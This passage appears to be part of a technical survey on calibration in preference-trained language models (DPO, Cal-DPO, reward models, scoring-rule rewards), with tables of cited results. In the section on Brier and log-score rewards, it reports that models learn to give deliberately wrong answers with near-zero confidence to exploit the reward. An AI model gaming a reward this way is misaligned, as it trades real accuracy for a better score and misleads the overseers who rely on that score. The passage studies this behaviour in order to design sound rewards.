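| 100/0 | infinite | 0.60 | yes |

The loss from fine-tuning on sampled answers is lowest at the 60/40 split, because negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. Reward is highest at 100/0, which is strict rejecting. All four splits satisfy outranking, so outranking neither requires nor prevents calibration.

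A model that always answers X could still be calibrated if it also reported 60% confidence. But a reward for correctness alone doesn't teach it to do so, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model reports, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out.

### How β distorts the raters' preferences

DPO can reproduce the raters' split, but only at the right β. By the formula for the ideal ratio given earlier, a 75% majority multiplies the reference odds by 3 to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the results are:

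| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of the pair's probability on the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 243 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | about 59,000 | 99.998% |

At β = 0.1, even the 60/40 question would become 98/2.

The raters' split can still be recovered from a perfectly trained model. In DPO, the difference in implicit reward between two responses is β times the change in their log-odds. With β = 0.1 and odds that have changed by a factor of 59,049, the difference is 0.1 × log 59,049 = log 3, which corresponds to 75% of raters preferring the favored response. The model can therefore predict the raters' choices accurately while almost never writing the response that a quarter of them prefer.

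When each pair has a single label, it may not be possible to recover how raters were split. The loss then treats the one rater's choice as unanimous, and Fisch and colleagues showed that the margin has no finite limit. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the same response in every pair, and one randomly chosen rater labels each pair. A second rater would agree with the first 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a model that fits every label perfectly would predict agreement nearly 100% of the time. A model that can't memorize each pair's label may do better, because conflicting labels on similar pairs pull its prediction towards 75% for the majority's choice.

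Reward models face a similar pressure. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the dispreferred response. If a small probability ε moves from rating k to k + 1 for the preferred response, this objective rises by

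ε · (probability that the dispreferred response has rating k)

The change is never negative, and the same holds for moving the dispreferred response's probability down a rating. If the label is always the same, training therefore pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the dispreferred one towards 1, even if both are mediocre. If a quarter of the labels favoured the other response, the log loss would be lowest at a predicted preference of 75% for the response that is usually preferred.

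This pressure didn't make calibration worse in practice. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.267 before this training and 0.106 after it. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which confined ratings to 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, lowered the ECE to 0.052. These labels supply the absolute information that a pairwise comparison leaves out. The researchers measured calibration against the same three levels of quality, not against how raters split.

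### Measurements after training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) credit OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the finding that preference training harms calibration. They measured calibration in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the relative probabilities of the answer letters as the model's confidence. The models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.142 and 0.201.

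The researchers chose these models for their poor calibration, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The researchers suggest that DPO and RLHF train a model to strongly favor one of two responses, and that the model then does the same with answer letters.

ECE can fall even when a model becomes more confident, as long as its accuracy rises faster. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward of 1 for each right answer on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 93% to about 100%. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

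### How much of the error comes from the loss

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) provide the best evidence on the loss itself. They used three methods to train copies of Qwen 3 4B on the same data from seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the relative probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

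| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Because the model and data were held fixed, the objective probably caused the large gap between fine-tuning and the other two methods. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, so fine-tuning applied a proper scoring rule directly to the probability that Xie and colleagues later measured.

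However, the experiment doesn't show that DPO damages calibration. DPO lowered the ECE of the starting model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop of 0.046 to higher accuracy, which would account for about 0.03 of it if confidence had not changed. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means the model's confidence became less useful for finding mistakes.

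Fine-tuning mattered when the model's confidence determined whether it looked up documents before answering a trivia question. As the confidence threshold for a lookup increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's lookup rate rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. The fine-tuned model's rate rose from 2% to 84%.

The way a researcher elicits confidence also affects the result. Damani and colleagues tried several methods on answers from the HotpotQA model they had trained only for correctness. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

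| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Linear probe on the model's last layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Always 63% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The stated number was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the token probabilities separated them somewhat. The probe had a much lower ECE, but its Brier score was slightly worse than that of always reporting 63%. The ranking of methods also varies between studies. Damani and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

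Sampling at a temperature below 1 can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Each logit is divided by the temperature T, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the more likely token. Estimating the model's confidence from how often its sampled answers agree will then give too high a figure.

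Temperature scaling applies the same operation as a correction, using the T that gives the lowest ECE on a validation set. In tests by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, it removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE. A good part of the error was therefore a uniform exaggeration of the odds, like the one a low β produces, that a single temperature could correct.

### Correcting confidence after preference training

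Xiao, Hou and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their right answers. A second version adds a penalty for miscalibration and also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much more. This version sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer and measures accuracy in each bin. The penalty then moves confidence towards that accuracy. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same datasets.

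| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Version with question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

The first version raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the second by 17 to 23. Part of the benefit may come from the new factual data rather than the change of loss. When the researchers used the calibration penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

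Temperature scaling does better than calibration-aware fine-tuning in some comparisons. The ECE in the table covers only each model's most probable answer. When the ECE covered the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling did better on all four models. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, it did slightly better on two of the four models even when the ECE covered only the most probable answer.

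Restoring calibration did not undo the preference training. After calibration-aware fine-tuning, all four models ranked UltraFeedback pairs at least as accurately as before, and Llama's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned versions beat the originals 46% to 62% of the time.

### A different meaning of calibration in Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use "calibrated" to mean that implicit rewards have the same scale as the true rewards. With s = log(π / π_ref) for each response, their loss is

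−log σ(s_pref − s_dis) + (s_pref − 1/(2β))² + (s_dis + 1/(2β))²

The squared terms set a target for each response separately, so the preferred response can't lose probability without raising the loss. In the five-output example with β = 1, the loss is lowest when A has a probability of about 0.55 and C about 0.11.

The method gives a finite margin even with a single label, but it uses the same targets for every pair. With β = 1, these targets correspond to a 73% majority, whether the raters were unanimous or almost evenly divided. The method therefore doesn't calibrate the model to the raters' preferences unless real rewards replace the fixed targets.

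Cal-DPO kept the preferred response's implicit reward positive during training, while DPO's fell below zero. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model scored 34.9 on GSM8K and 21.7 on IFEval when trained with Cal-DPO, compared with 21.8 and 10.5 with DPO. These scores support Cal-DPO as a remedy for likelihood displacement, but they measure ability and so give little evidence of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

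### Rewards built from proper scoring rules

Damani and colleagues instead train the model to state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model reports its true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its probability honestly. In the X and Y example, answering X earns an average of 0.36 with 60% confidence and 0.20 with 100% confidence, while answering Y with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

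On HotpotQA, this reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the new model's ECE was still only 0.09 without that analysis. The new model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have had if it had always reported 62%. On unfamiliar datasets, its ECE was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's 0.46 but still high.

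The Brier score would be a poor reward on its own. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

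| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Negative Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to answer wrongly if, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. When the penalty is twice the Brier score, a right answer at that confidence earns about −1 and a wrong one about 0. A model with less than a 50% chance of being right then earns more by deliberately answering wrongly with almost no confidence, which is consistent with the larger losses on hard questions. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. The same two rewards hardly changed accuracy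 on easy problems in one mathematics dataset but reduced it to almost zero throughout another, so the theory doesn't predict exactly when a model will learn the exploit.

Another solution is to train confidence separately from the answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that a strictly proper scoring rule then brings the model's average confidence on a question to its true success rate, without directly changing its answers.

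However, reporting a calibrated confidence doesn't preserve alternative answers. The best strategy under Damani and colleagues' reward is to answer X every time and report 60%, so Y disappears just as it does under a reward for correctness alone. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that calibrates the answer probabilities themselves, for a model that chooses among listed options. It subtracts the probability the model gave to the sampled answer from the correctness reward. If the model gives X a probability of 0.8, answering X earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average and answering Y earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so training shifts probability back to Y until the split is 60/40. Over three runs, the average ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training, and accuracy was nearly the same.
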